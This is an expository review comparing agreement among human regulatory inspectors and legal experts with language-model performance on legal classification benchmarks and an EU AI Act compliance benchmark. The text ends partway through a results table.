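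Another part of the Wisconsin project supports the Braithwaites' argument more directly. Researchers sent pairs of nursing-home professionals to nine homes to rate the quality of care on just 11 criteria. The average reliability was 0.78, so American raters could judge American homes fairly consistently with a short list. In a later sample of 65 homes, scores on this list had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of citations from government inspectors, which means the citations hardly reflected the differences the raters saw.

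### How more rules can reduce agreement

The Braithwaites observed that American inspectors looked for provisions that fitted their overall impression of a home. Once a team had found provisions for the problems it had noticed, the leader marked all the others as met without reading them or asking whether anyone had checked them. Some provisions were no longer used at all, and one inspector estimated that the team used about 10% of the state regulations repeatedly and most of the others never. The problems a team found also depended on its members' professions, so a team with a pharmacist found pharmacy problems and one with a nurse found nursing problems.

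In one home, the food problems looked so serious that the team ran out of time to investigate them. The team passed the home on every dietary standard and booked a specialist, who failed the home on many of the same standards two weeks later. Because the team had never judged whether the home met those standards, the sharp difference between the two reports was not a real disagreement.

A long list also gives inspectors more discretion. One inspector said they could cite a problem under a provision the home had already breached, which made it a repeat violation, or under another where the citation would have no real consequences. How hard a team searched for more provisions depended partly on how serious it thought the home's problems were overall and how hard the managers seemed to be trying.

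Precise rules can also fail to fit the situation. In Chicago, an inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet, which the rules prohibited. Neither resident could use the toilet, and moving either of them would have been upsetting. He ignored the breach but warned the managers that a colleague might cite them for it. The Braithwaites think Australian inspectors would have agreed, because their instructions were to consider only the outcome for residents.

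They anticipate the objection that their result is a statistical artefact, since an inspector with 500 provisions has 499 wrong ones to choose from, while an inspector with 31 has only 30. They reply that this does not help a home that has been treated inconsistently, and that a system with so many ways to go wrong is badly designed. But two inspectors who cite the same problem under different provisions at least agree that there is a problem, as with the English hospital inspectors who agreed on ratings but not on domains. The choice of provision matters to the home only if it changes the penalty.

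Detailed rules do not always make decisions less consistent. In *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, a review of ways to make officials more consistent, Ho and Sherman (2017) cite evidence that sentencing rules can reduce disparities between judges. A judge passing sentence has to choose a penalty for an existing conviction, whereas a nursing-home inspector has to search a whole building for breaches of hundreds of provisions. The number of rules someone has to keep in mind at once may therefore matter more than how precise each rule is. This is relevant to anyone drafting long lists of requirements, including technical standards under the EU AI Act.

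The Australian study can't settle this, because the two countries differed in too many ways. Australian teams had fewer and broader standards, but they also relied more on residents, discussed every standard and had to justify their ratings to managers. The Braithwaites accept that their claim about the two countries "may simply not be true", since all the studies were small and had design flaws, but they would be surprised if it were wrong, because it also fits what they saw at 103 inspections. Their figures show only that raters agreed within New South Wales and within Victoria. They suspected from their fieldwork that there was serious inconsistency between states, so the same written standard of "dignity" might have been applied differently to residents in different states.

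### Joint inspections in King County

In a trial in King County, which includes Seattle, Daniel Ho and Becky Elias tested discussion separately from the wording of the rules, since all the food inspectors used the same health code. A randomly selected half spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading inspections, scored violations independently and then discussed their differences. These inspectors also met every week, and the county used the disagreements to decide which parts of the code needed training or written guidance. The other half worked as usual. According to Ho and Sherman, this was the only randomized trial of peer review in a government agency.

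The best-known result is that inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time, but sources describe this disagreement differently. Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016), the county's own summary, doesn't specify what the 60% is a percentage of. Stanford Lawyer, the law school's magazine, describes it as disagreement about "health code implementation". *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that the two inspectors cited major code items differently in 60% of inspections. The figure is therefore a share of inspections, and a difference on one major item was presumably enough for an inspection to count as a disagreement.

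This makes the result less alarming than it sounds. If a form had 25 major items and disagreements on them were independent, two inspectors who agreed on each item 96% of the time would still differ on at least one item in about 64% of inspections. The inspectors also cited different items even when they agreed about the risks to food. But Ho and Elias explain in their earlier essay that inspectors also differed over how large a risk was and how the code applied to particular circumstances. Any of these differences could change a restaurant's published score.

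To see whether peer review had a lasting effect, Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out on their own. Peer review increased the number of violations they recorded by 17% to 19%. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, which brought them closer to their stricter colleagues. Ho concludes that peer review "appeared to decrease variability across inspectors". Ho and Elias also report better consistency, but add that substantial differences between inspectors remained. The trial cannot separate the effect of the joint visits from that of the weekly meetings or the new guidance.

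The county made peer review permanent, with joint inspections every month or two, and designed its new restaurant ratings to allow for the remaining inconsistency between inspectors. Each rating uses the average number of critical violations over four inspections, so one unusually strict visit matters less. The county then compares the restaurant with others in the same ZIP code. Inspectors mostly work in particular ZIP codes, so a strict inspector lowers the scores of all the restaurants being compared. This adjustment works for a ranking but would not work for a legal requirement with a fixed pass mark, since having the same strict inspector as its neighbours doesn't excuse a business that breaks the law.

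### Checklists and revised forms

*Do Checklists Make a Difference?* (Ho, Sherman and Wyman, 2018) tested a cheaper remedy in the same county. When King County revised its health code in 2005, it put the critical violations, about half of the total, on a checklist. Inspectors still had to recall the others, as they had previously done for all of them. Most of the code changed at the same time, but 15 violations happened to change only in format, which made the test possible.

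Among violations that stayed the same in both versions of the code, the researchers compared the change in citations for those that moved to the checklist with the change for those that did not. Any general improvement in hygiene or change in enforcement should have affected both groups, so a difference between them would suggest that the checklist had an effect. The data covered 95,087 inspections between 2001 and 2009 by 37 inspectors who had worked under both versions. The analysis accounted for differences between inspectors and between restaurants.

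The checklist had no appreciable effect, and the sample was large enough to rule out a moderate one. But inspectors' behaviour changed markedly when the revision made a violation more prominent, even if the violation itself stayed the same. Ho and colleagues suggest that the benefits attributed to checklists probably come from simplifying the work and concentrating on the highest risks. Their result fits what the Braithwaites saw in American nursing homes, where every provision was on the form and inspectors ticked most of them without thinking. However, the study measured how often inspectors cited violations, not whether two inspectors would cite the same ones. A checklist could increase agreement between inspectors without changing the average citation rate.

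In *Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments* (2014), Tuijn, van den Bergh and colleagues report a randomized trial at the Dutch Health Care Inspectorate in which a revised inspection instrument improved neither the reliability nor the validity of inspectors' judgments. Both improved after a consensus meeting, but this evidence is weaker than the trial evidence because it comes from comparing judgments before and after the meeting, and something else may have changed in the meantime. Sending more inspectors on each visit also raised both, much as agreement rose when Boyd and colleagues combined English hospital inspectors into groups.

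The design of a form can still affect agreement. In an earlier review of ways to reduce disagreement between raters, *Reducing interrater variability and improving health care*, Tuijn, Janssens and colleagues (2012) found that improving the instrument was very effective when the instrument was highly technical. A clearer scale on a measuring device removes errors that discussion cannot. Deciding whether a hospital's care is adequate depends much more on the inspector's judgment. In *Evaluating instruments for regulation of health care in the Netherlands*, Tuijn, Robben and colleagues (2011) compared lightly and highly structured instruments and found that the meaning of inspectors' judgments varied under both. They recommended explicit standards, but also thought that inspectors had to be committed to the instrument and trained to use it.

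### Training

Regulators nearly always train inspectors before sending them out, but there is very little research on whether this makes their decisions more consistent. Ho and Sherman found almost no systematic evidence on training before officials start work. More research covers training for people already in the job, particularly doctors. Reviews of doctors' training found small improvements in their performance and in patients' outcomes. The most effective courses were longer and interactive, used several teaching methods, and were designed for small groups from one discipline. In a review of evidence on regulating health and social care, the King's Fund (2025), a British health think tank, calls training for inspectors vital. Its recommendations include peer support and workloads that leave inspectors enough time to learn.

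*The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* describes two studies of psychiatrists who judged how much work patients could still do. More intensive training may have increased agreement, but by less than the people who relied on these evaluations expected, and it did not change reliability. The studies were not randomized, so the gain in agreement is uncertain.

Agreement can improve without reliability improving, because agreement here measures how close two psychiatrists' scores are for the same patient, while reliability also depends on how well the scores distinguish between patients. Suppose training led psychiatrists to move every score halfway towards the middle of the scale. The gaps between psychiatrists would halve, but so would the differences between patients. The psychiatrists would look more consistent without being any better at judging who could work.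 Something similar could happen with compliance assessors who learn to avoid extreme scores.

### More correct or only more alike

On this evidence, discussion and larger teams raise agreement more than checklists or redesigned forms do, although the measured gains are mostly modest. It is less clear whether they also make inspectors more accurate. The Braithwaites' raters were probably right more often after conferring. About half of their disagreements arose because the two sides had collected different information, and the second rater, who worked alone, admitted to having missed something more often than the team did. Sharing that information should make verdicts more accurate as well as more consistent. The other half came from different interpretations, where agreement might mean only that one side had persuaded the other. Unlike the students who revised their labels for EU provisions,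 these raters knew what the other side thought, so some may simply have deferred.

Agreement in Australia was also high partly because inspectors did not look for some problems. One standard required homes to help residents keep control of their financial affairs. Inspectors asked the person in charge how the system worked, looked at some documents and asked residents and visitors whether they had any problems. Two teams that did this would usually give the same rating. If one team had audited every account, it might have found that the home was defrauding residents, and the teams would then have disagreed because one had done a better job. American inspectors checked systematically for mistakes in giving out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors consistently missed such problems on their initial visits.

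In King County, some of the additional citations almost certainly reflected better inspections. Three inspectors mentioned learning from their colleague Ray Solis, who had 18 years' experience and used to ask deli managers to take apart their meat slicers. A slicer that looked spotless but was dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak the year before. But an owner of a fast-food chain suspected that inspectors had often noticed violations and only given verbal advice. If so, part of the 17% to 19% increase in citations came from writing down problems that inspectors already knew about, which would make official records more complete without inspectors having become better at finding problems.

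The county later collected the kind of evidence that could separate these explanations, though for a different purpose. When it began to display ratings at restaurants, it sent independent contractors, trained in part by the US Food and Drug Administration, to observe risky food handling without giving the restaurants a report. Ho and Elias say the contractors found no appreciable change in these risks, but official inspectors cited fewer critical violations. The inspectors seem to have become more lenient once their ratings were displayed. If they had all become more lenient to the same degree, a study of agreement would not have detected the change.

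The Dutch study comes closest to showing that discussion improves accuracy, because validity rose along with reliability. But this line of research measures validity against the inspectorate's own corporate standard, and inspectors tended to give more favourable judgments than that standard called for. A meeting that brings them into line can help an organization apply one policy everywhere, but it does not show that the policy is a correct reading of the law. A court might reject that reading however consistently the inspectors applied it.

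## How language models score on legal classification and interpretation datasets

Researchers score language models against reference labels, much as the Dutch study judged inspectors against their inspectorate's own standard. A score therefore depends on the model, who chose the labels, and whether other experts would have chosen the same ones.

The tasks also vary widely in how much interpretation they require, from deciding whether a public comment concerns a particular duty to identifying the legal philosophy behind a judge's reasoning or the unstated rule that a court applied. None of the datasets below covers AI regulation, which has its own dataset, AIReg-Bench.

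### Duties in US environmental rules

Before a US agency issues a rule, it publishes a proposal and invites comments. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) examined whether comments to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were associated with changes to specific obligations, such as deadlines or reporting requirements. They extracted the obligations in 36 rulemakings and matched them to 70,075 comments. Software first searched the rules for words such as "must" and "shall", and OpenAI's GPT-5 then checked each candidate. In one proposed rule, the word search led to 569 obligations, and a further pass found another 278, about a third of the total. Many of these additional obligations were in definitions or passive sentences.

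Fan and Yao each checked the same 66 extracted obligations, all from a rule on renewable fuel, and agreed on every rating. They rated 53 good, 10 borderline and 3 bad, so 95% of the extractions were correct if the borderline ones count and 80% if they don't. The three bad ones were sentences such as "EPA may publish", which give the agency a choice. The system treated them as duties on companies, so it got both the type of statement and the party it applied to wrong. Fan and Yao did not measure how many obligations the system missed.

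The two raters also labelled 100 pairs of comments and obligations without seeing GPT-5's answers. They agreed on every pair about whether the comment addressed the obligation (kappa 1.00), and almost always on the comment's stance, meaning whether it supported the obligation, opposed it or suggested a change (0.95). GPT-5's kappa with each rater was 0.82 on whether the comment addressed the obligation. Since roughly half of the comments did, this means GPT-5 gave a different answer from the raters on about nine of the 100 pairs. On stance, its kappa with each rater was about 0.70. The raters had also designed the categories, so outsiders would probably agree with each other less than these two did.

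The balanced sample may also overstate GPT-5's performance. In the full data, GPT-5 judged that the comment addressed the obligation in only 20,126 of 398,509 candidate pairs (5%). If 5% of its "no" answers were wrong, it missed about 19,000 matches, nearly as many as it found. An automated search for rare breaches could have the same problem.

Fan and Yao then judged whether each change between the proposed and final rule was editorial or substantive, counting it as substantive if a company would have to behave differently. Their kappa was 0.82. They had used text-similarity software for this step instead of GPT-5, and its kappa with their final labels was only 0.14. Such software measures how much of the wording stays the same, so it can easily miss a change from 30 days to 10. They suggest replacing it with a language model but have not yet tested one.

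### Rights and duties in leases

The same sentence in a contract often gives one party a duty and the other a right. "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord" is an obligation for the tenant and an entitlement for the landlord. *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language* (Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) introduced LexDeMod, a dataset that records both. It contains 7,092 sentences from 23 leases. Crowd workers labelled each sentence from one party's point of view at a time, as an obligation, entitlement, permission or prohibition, or as stating that the party had no obligation or no entitlement.

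The workers were not lawyers, but 25 of them had answered all ten questions in a qualifying test correctly. Three did most of the labelling. Alpha for these three averaged 0.65 across the types of statement, close to the law students' initial 0.69 for obligations in EU regulations. The 0.65 comes from only about 500 sentences. Once Sancheti and colleagues were satisfied with the agreement, they collected a single label for each remaining sentence.

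LexDeMod shows why keyword searches cannot classify provisions reliably. "Shall" made up 44.6% of the words and phrases that annotators marked as signalling a right or duty, but it introduced entitlements as well as obligations, and sometimes the absence of an entitlement or obligation. Sancheti and colleagues trained language models available in 2022 on the labelled leases and tested them. There seem to be no published LexDeMod results for current models, so the dataset cannot show how these models compare with its annotators.

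### Confidentiality agreements

A more common test is to decide whether a contract supports a statement. *ContractNLI*, by Koreeda and Manning (2021), uses 607 non-disclosure agreements, in which one party promises to keep another's information confidential. They wrote 17 statements, such as "Receiving Party may create a copy of some Confidential Information in some circumstances". For each contract and statement, the reader decides whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it.

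Paralegals reviewed the 17 statements, but lawyers did not label the contracts. A computational linguistics researcher made the final decisions on the labels, with help from two crowd workers on most of the contracts. The dataset therefore has no measure of expert agreement to compare with a model's score.

Koreeda and Manning trained a version of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, on 423 labelled contracts. It matched 87.5% of the labels on the 123 test contracts. Two teams have since tried much newer models on the same contracts, with instructions but no training on the labels. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mostly tested commercial models. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) tested models that an organisation can run on its own computers, because government inspectorates often can't send confidential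 documents to an outside company.

| Model | Year of test | Trained on labelled contracts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (larger relative of BERT) | 2021 | Yes | 89.2% |
| BERT | 2021 | Yes | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | No | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2026 | No | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | No | 82.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | No | 81.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2026 | No | 81.2% |
| Most common answer to each statement | 2021 | Not applicable | 67.4% |

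BERT's lead over GPT-6 Astra probably has more to do with the labeller's habits than with a better understanding of contracts. The test uses the same 17 statements as the training data, so BERT had seen 423 labelled answers to each one. It could learn which answers were common and how the labeller treated recurring borderline clauses. Always giving the most common answer to each statement scores 67.4% without reading a contract (bottom row). Astra had only a short set of instructions.

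One such habit could be how the labeller chooses between "contradiction" and "not mentioned". Suppose an agreement allows the recipient to use information only to evaluate a merger and never mentions copying. A reader could conclude that the agreement does not address copying, or that it rules out at least some copies. Zhang and colleagues found that models differed widely on these two labels. In a sample of 93 contracts with one statement each, Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 85% of the statements labelled "not mentioned" but only 66% of those labelled "contradiction". Jev, a cheaper system that chooses from fixed answers, was right on 60% of the "not mentioned" statements and 92% of the contradictions. Only 13 of the statements were contradictions, so the exact figures are uncertain. The models also changed some answers when the researchers asked for them in a different format.

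Contradictions are the closest thing in this dataset to breaches, and the newer models do comparatively better at identifying them. Baratov and colleagues report an F1 score on contradictions of 0.44 for Gemma 4 and 0.36 for BERT. F1 combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives it finds), and a perfect score is 1. Both scores are low, but an inspectorate that cares most about breaches might prefer Gemma 4 despite its lower accuracy.

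Only a panel of lawyers could determine how many of the recent models' "errors" are real. The panel could relabel the answers on which several models agree with one another but not with the dataset. Until then, a model that scores 83% may be misreading one answer in six, or it may be misreading far fewer and often disagreeing with one researcher's labels.

### LegalBench

LegalBench combines many tasks from different contributors. The tasks include recalling and applying rules, spotting legal issues, interpreting clauses, predicting outcomes and identifying the purpose of an argument. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a leaderboard run by a company that tests models, ranks 151 models by their accuracy on these tasks. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.6%, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 88.3%.

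Progress on the leaderboard has slowed. GPT-3.5 scores 64.4% and GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, scores 80.5%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 87.0% in November 2025, and the best score has risen by only about 1.5 points since then. The questions models still miss may be very hard, or some of the reference answers may be wrong or debatable.

An example question from the leaderboard suggests that debatable answers are part of the problem. It asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil lawsuits in US federal courts, describe notice requirements. The reference answer is Rule 4, which covers notifying someone that they are being sued. One model got no credit for naming Rule 5, which covers the papers that the parties send each other later, although it also mentioned Rule 4 as another source of notice requirements. Vals AI concedes that the question is tricky because both rules deal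 with notice, but considers it implicit that the question is about notice of a lawsuit. A lawyer could reasonably have asked which kind of notice was meant.

The scores also reflect more than legal knowledge. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length before answering, scores 67.3%, while V3, the model it is based on, scores 80.8%. R1 is unlikely to have lost that much legal knowledge, so the difference may come from how it presents its answers. The leaderboard does not report how often lawyers agree on the questions, and an average across such different tasks would be hard to compare with lawyers' agreement even if it did.

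### An early comparison with lawyers

*Better Call GPT* (Martin et al., 2024) scored people and models against the senior lawyers' majority verdicts. Outsourced reviewers and a November 2023 version of GPT-4 both had an F1 score of 0.87 for judging whether each contract met each standard in the playbook, and junior lawyers scored 0.86. GPT-4 found 91% of the problems and junior lawyers found 85%, but a larger share of the problems GPT-4 reported were false alarms.

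Finding the relevant clause was harder for everyone. Outsourced reviewers scored 0.77, the best model (another version of GPT-4) 0.74 and junior lawyers 0.67. A junior lawyer took 56 minutes per contract and cost $74, while the November version of GPT-4 took under five minutes and cost 25 cents.

With only ten contracts, the difference between 0.86 and 0.87 means very little. It is also unclear what score a senior lawyer would get against a panel of other senior lawyers. Martin and colleagues do report how consistent each group was, but they use Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that the psychologist Lee Cronbach described in 1951 for checking whether the questions on a test measure the same thing. Here the reviewers take the place of the questions:

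alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − S / T)

There are k reviewers. S is the sum of the variances (a measure of spread) of their individual scores, and T is the variance of the items' total scores across reviewers. If the reviewers tend to score the same items high and the same items low, the totals spread out, T becomes large compared with S, and alpha approaches 1.

Cronbach's alpha doesn't measure whether two reviewers gave the same score. The two imaginary auditors would have an alpha of 1 even though their scores always differed by one point. This is less of a problem with yes-or-no verdicts, but alpha can still overstate agreement. Suppose one reviewer finds that a contract fails 10 of 100 standards, and another finds that it fails the same 10 and 10 more. Alpha is 0.78 and Cohen's kappa is 0.62, even though one reviewer found twice as many problems as the other.

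Alpha also rises with the number of reviewers, even if each pair agrees no more often. If the average correlation between two reviewers is 0.5, alpha is 0.67 for two reviewers, 0.80 for four and 0.91 for ten. Martin and colleagues interpret an alpha of 0.92 for all their human reviewers together as "a very strong consensus", but it may be that high partly because it combines three groups. The senior lawyers' alpha of 0.72 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.56 if there were two lawyers and 0.39 if there were four, assuming they were equally strict.

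The outsourced reviewers all gave identical yes-or-no verdicts (alpha of 1), but their F1 score was 0.87, so in some cases they all disagreed with the senior lawyers' majority. They may have agreed with each other because they followed the same instructions.

### How Supreme Court justices reason

*Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023) uses a task that is difficult even for trained people, identifying the style of judging in paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions. The styles come from the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. In the "formal" style, judges apply rules mechanically and leave policy to the legislature. In the "grand" style, they also consider whether the result makes sense in its social and economic setting. Four upper-year law students labelled paragraphs as formal, grand or neither.

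The students spent weeks labelling opinions, discussing their disagreements and revising a codebook. Agreement rose after the team added a chart that broke the decision into a series of questions. Alpha was 0.63 across the three labels on the 2,748 paragraphs the team kept. The students marked their labels as "low confidence" for 11% of the formal paragraphs and 2% of those with neither style.

Thalken and colleagues first gave models the simpler task of deciding whether a paragraph contained either kind of reasoning. GPT-4 was given a description of such reasoning but was not trained on the labels. It found 89% of the relevant paragraphs, but only 43% of the paragraphs it picked were relevant. That means it picked about two-thirds of all paragraphs, when only about one-third were relevant. LEGAL-BERT, a small model trained first on legal texts and then on the students' labels, had an average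 F1 score of 0.82.

The published average for GPT-4 is 0.46, but its scores for the two answers, 0.58 and 0.57, would average about 0.58. By either figure, it did much worse than LEGAL-BERT. The models without training also did poorly at telling formal from grand reasoning, even when the researchers gave them the codebook's definitions, its examples or the steps in its decision chart.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, which received a few written instructions, while the students had weeks of discussion and LEGAL-BERT had thousands of examples the students had labeled. As in the Braithwaites' account of Australian nursing-home inspectors, much of the shared understanding seems to have come from discussion and practice rather than the written rules. Thalken and colleagues conclude that complex tasks still need labels from experts, but GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and a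 current model might do much better with the same codebook.

### Unstated rules in French judgments

Lawyers can easily search for judgments that cite a particular article of the French Civil Code, but they have much more trouble finding those that apply it without naming it. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* presents a benchmark of 1,015 pairs for this task. Two experts agreed on the pairs with a kappa of 0.33. A third expert settled the 339 disputed pairs and decided in 93% of them that the court had not applied the article.

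One disputed passage came from a consumer credit case. The court held that a copy of a loan offer was only a "beginning of proof in writing", a concept in article 1361 of the Civil Code. One expert therefore thought the court had applied article 1361. A second pointed out that consumer credit falls under a different code with its own rules of proof, and a third agreed. The main model, which combined four smaller models trained on the final labels, wrongly predicted with 87% confidence that the court had applied the article.

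The main model matched 77% of the final labels. The published figures imply that, of the two experts who helped produce those labels, the more generous one matched about 75% and the stricter one 91%. The model's score looks better when compared with the more generous expert's, although the model had the advantage of learning from labels that included the third expert's decisions.

The team's main finding is that model errors concentrate where experts disagree. The main model gave 66 false positives, and 45 of these (68%) were on disputed pairs. The 68% figure overstates the effect, because the experts had disputed 56% of all the pairs whose final label was "no". Even if the errors had been spread evenly, about 37 of the 66 would have been on disputed pairs. A fairer comparison is between the error rates, which were 14.3% on the disputed negatives and 8.4% on the undisputed ones.

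The same tendency appeared in every model the team trained, though it was not statistically significant in all of them. It held when the team controlled for the length of the texts and how many words they shared. Only 25 of the disputed pairs had a final label of "yes", too few to draw a conclusion about missed matches. The models were also as confident on disputed pairs as on others, so a lawyer could not use their confidence to identify which answers needed a second look.

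Models that had no training on the labels did much worse. The team tested ten, all openly available and fairly small, and most answered yes far too often. Their best F1 score was 0.66, compared with 0.61 for answering yes to every pair. A simple program that counted words and learned from the labels was right on 71% of pairs, more than any of the ten models. As in the HIPAA study, a program could match many of the experts' labels without understanding the law.

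The benchmark is harder than a random sample of judgments would be because the researchers kept only pairs for which OpenAI's o3 answered yes. Of these 1,015 pairs, o3 was wrong on 565. Experts also checked 100 pairs that o3 had rejected and agreed with every rejection. A lawyer could therefore have used o3 to discard irrelevant passages but would have had to check the ones it kept. Even the small models were useful for ranking. When the researchers combined the votes of four of them with measures of text similarity, 76% of the top 200 passages were correct.

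### How current the results are

The table gives the best published result for a model that received instructions but no training on the dataset's labels. Many of these scores come from models that developers have since replaced.

| Dataset | Agreement between people | Best result | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA comments (Fan and Yao) | Kappa 1.00 | Kappa 0.82 | GPT-5, from 2025 |
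| LexDeMod (Sancheti and colleagues) | Alpha 0.65, crowd workers | None published | 2022 or earlier |
| ContractNLI (Koreeda and Manning) | One main labeller | 83.2% accuracy | 2026 |
| LegalBench (Vals AI) | Not reported | 88.6% accuracy | 2026 |
| Procurement contracts (Martin and colleagues) | Cronbach's alpha 0.72, senior lawyers | F1 0.87 | 2023 |
| Supreme Court reasoning (Thalken and colleagues) | Alpha 0.63 | F1 0.46, simpler task | GPT-4, from 2023 |
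| French Civil Code (*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*) | Kappa 0.33 | F1 0.66 | Small open models, mostly from 2024 |

On these datasets, nobody can yet compare a current leading model with experts who labelled the same items independently. Only ContractNLI and LegalBench have scores for 2026's leading models, and neither has a figure for agreement between lawyers. LexDeMod, the procurement contracts and the Supreme Court paragraphs have results only for models that are now badly out of date. The GPT-5 model used on the EPA comments is newer but already has several successors. The French benchmark is from 2026 but has no results for any leading commercial model.

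Closing this gap would take little work, because the French benchmark and LexDeMod are both public. Newer models would probably improve on many of the older scores, especially GPT-4's result on Supreme Court reasoning, but they might not outperform small models trained on the experts' labels. On ContractNLI, the best commercial model tested in 2026 still scores four points lower than a BERT model from 2021.

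## How language models score when judging compliance with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most of its detailed requirements on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or estimate whether someone will repay a loan. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must meet these requirements before putting it on the EU market. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models judge compliance with five of the Act's articles as legal experts do. Marino and Lane, who both worked on the study, also proposed the automated "Inspector" for AI systems, which would need this ability.

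| Article | What a high-risk system needs | Shortcomings the experts often noted |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A risk management process that continues throughout the system's life | Ignores risks to vulnerable groups, or leaves monitoring to the user |
| 10 | Relevant, sufficiently representative data, checked for bias | Known gaps and biases that the provider did not fix |
| 12 | Automatic logs that make the system's operation traceable | No record of the intermediate steps in a decision |
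| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system and intervene | No stop button or clear information about risks |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No technical fallback or active monitoring |

The last column comes from a summary of the experts' comments on the tested systems, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The articles set few numerical limits, so the assessor must decide what counts as "appropriate" or "sufficiently representative".

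### Fictional systems with planted breaches

Assessors rely heavily on technical documentation, in which a provider explains how it built and tested its system. Hardly any real documentation under the Act is public, and paying experts to write some would have been very expensive, so Marino and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, write 120 excerpts about fictional systems.

The model first invented systems for eight high-risk uses: traffic safety, gas supply, education, exam monitoring, hiring, dismissal, emergency dispatch and credit scoring. It then proposed ways a given system could breach one of the five articles. Its instructions were to propose realistic breaches that were "subtle and not blatant", and not to use lies or missing details in the documentation. Finally, it wrote the excerpt, presenting the facts without commenting on whether the system complied.

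Marino and colleagues used plans that steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. Each excerpt's reference label was the median score of three legal experts, who had not seen the plans and rated the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

The panel had six members: two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student. All six listed regulation as a specialism, but only two listed AI regulation. They attended a training session on the Act, and their instructions recommended an hour of further study and about 20 minutes per excerpt. They wrote a short justification for each score.

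### How far the experts agreed

The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, just below the 0.67 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions. Marino and colleagues call this moderate agreement and attribute it to the subjectivity of legal judgments. They add that no court has interpreted the Act yet and that the technical standards meant to clarify it are unfinished.

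Two of the six experts account for much of the disagreement. One had an average bias of −0.917 points and the other +0.600, so their scores for the same excerpt would typically differ by about a point and a half. Without these two experts, alpha rises to 0.786. Some of the English hospital inspectors also seemed stricter than others.

Marino and colleagues kept all six experts in their analysis. This was probably the right choice, because removing the people who disagree most nearly always raises agreement, and the strictest expert may have been the most careful reader. If experts differ mainly in strictness, discussing where to set the pass mark could improve agreement more than studying the Act further.

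The experts disagreed most on Articles 10 and 15, but the widest split on a single excerpt was on Article 9, where three experts rated a credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so the reference label is "very high probability of compliance". A model that agreed with the expert who gave a 1 would be four points off, the largest error possible on the scale.

The experts could also mark an excerpt as difficult to assess, but they rarely did. Like the lawyers in Martínez's study, they often disagreed with each other without feeling unsure.

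### A traffic system with gaps in its data

Marino and colleagues published one complete example, with the experts' reasons. It concerns SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, a fictional system that predicts road hazards for urban traffic control centres. The planted breach was of Article 10. The provider had trained the system mainly on data from affluent city districts, so it underestimated hazards elsewhere.

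The documentation describes the problem at length. Outlying neighbourhoods had about 35% of the road network but less than 12% of the incident reports. When incidents occurred there, SafeRoute's predicted risk was 17% lower on average. The provider gave more weight to the scarce data and tried synthetic data, but neither solved the problem. It then added warnings to the user documentation and recommended other risk assessment tools for those areas.

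The experts scored this excerpt 2, 3 and 3. The expert who gave it a 2 thought the data was unrepresentative and the provider's justifications were unreasonable, but did not give it a 1 because Article 10 has "few brightline requirements". Another credited the detail about the data's origin but wanted to know what effect the corrective measures had. The third listed five things that the provider had documented properly, but concluded that warning users was not enough.

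Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave a 3, for much the same reasons. Its explanation was that the provider had identified the bias thoroughly but had not resolved it, and that warnings and a narrower intended purpose "may not be considered sufficient mitigation for a high-risk system".

All three experts and the model found the same flaw, and none scored the system as likely to comply. The one-point difference between the experts is therefore less serious than a disagreement over what Article 10 requires would be. The difference may come partly from the scale, on which experts rated the probability of compliance. The third expert wrote that the system "does not fully comply", which sounds like a definite breach, but chose "moderate probability". This expert seems to have rated how far the system complied, whereas an expert rating the probability that it complied could have given the same system a 1.

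### Ten models against the median expert

The models received the same excerpts, system descriptions and articles as the experts, with very similar instructions. The table compares the models' scores with the experts' median scores, using quadratic weights for kappa.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Average difference from experts | Scored higher | Same score | Scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
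| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.23 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.07 | 16.7% | 57.5% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.24 | 30.8% | 58.3% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.46 | 42.5% | 52.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.15 | 20.0% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.49 | 42.5% | 53.3% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.11 | 22.5% | 41.7% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.19 | 20.8% | 38.3% | 40.8% |
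| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.26 | 39.2% | 40.0% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.74 | 54.2% | 44.2% | 1.7% |

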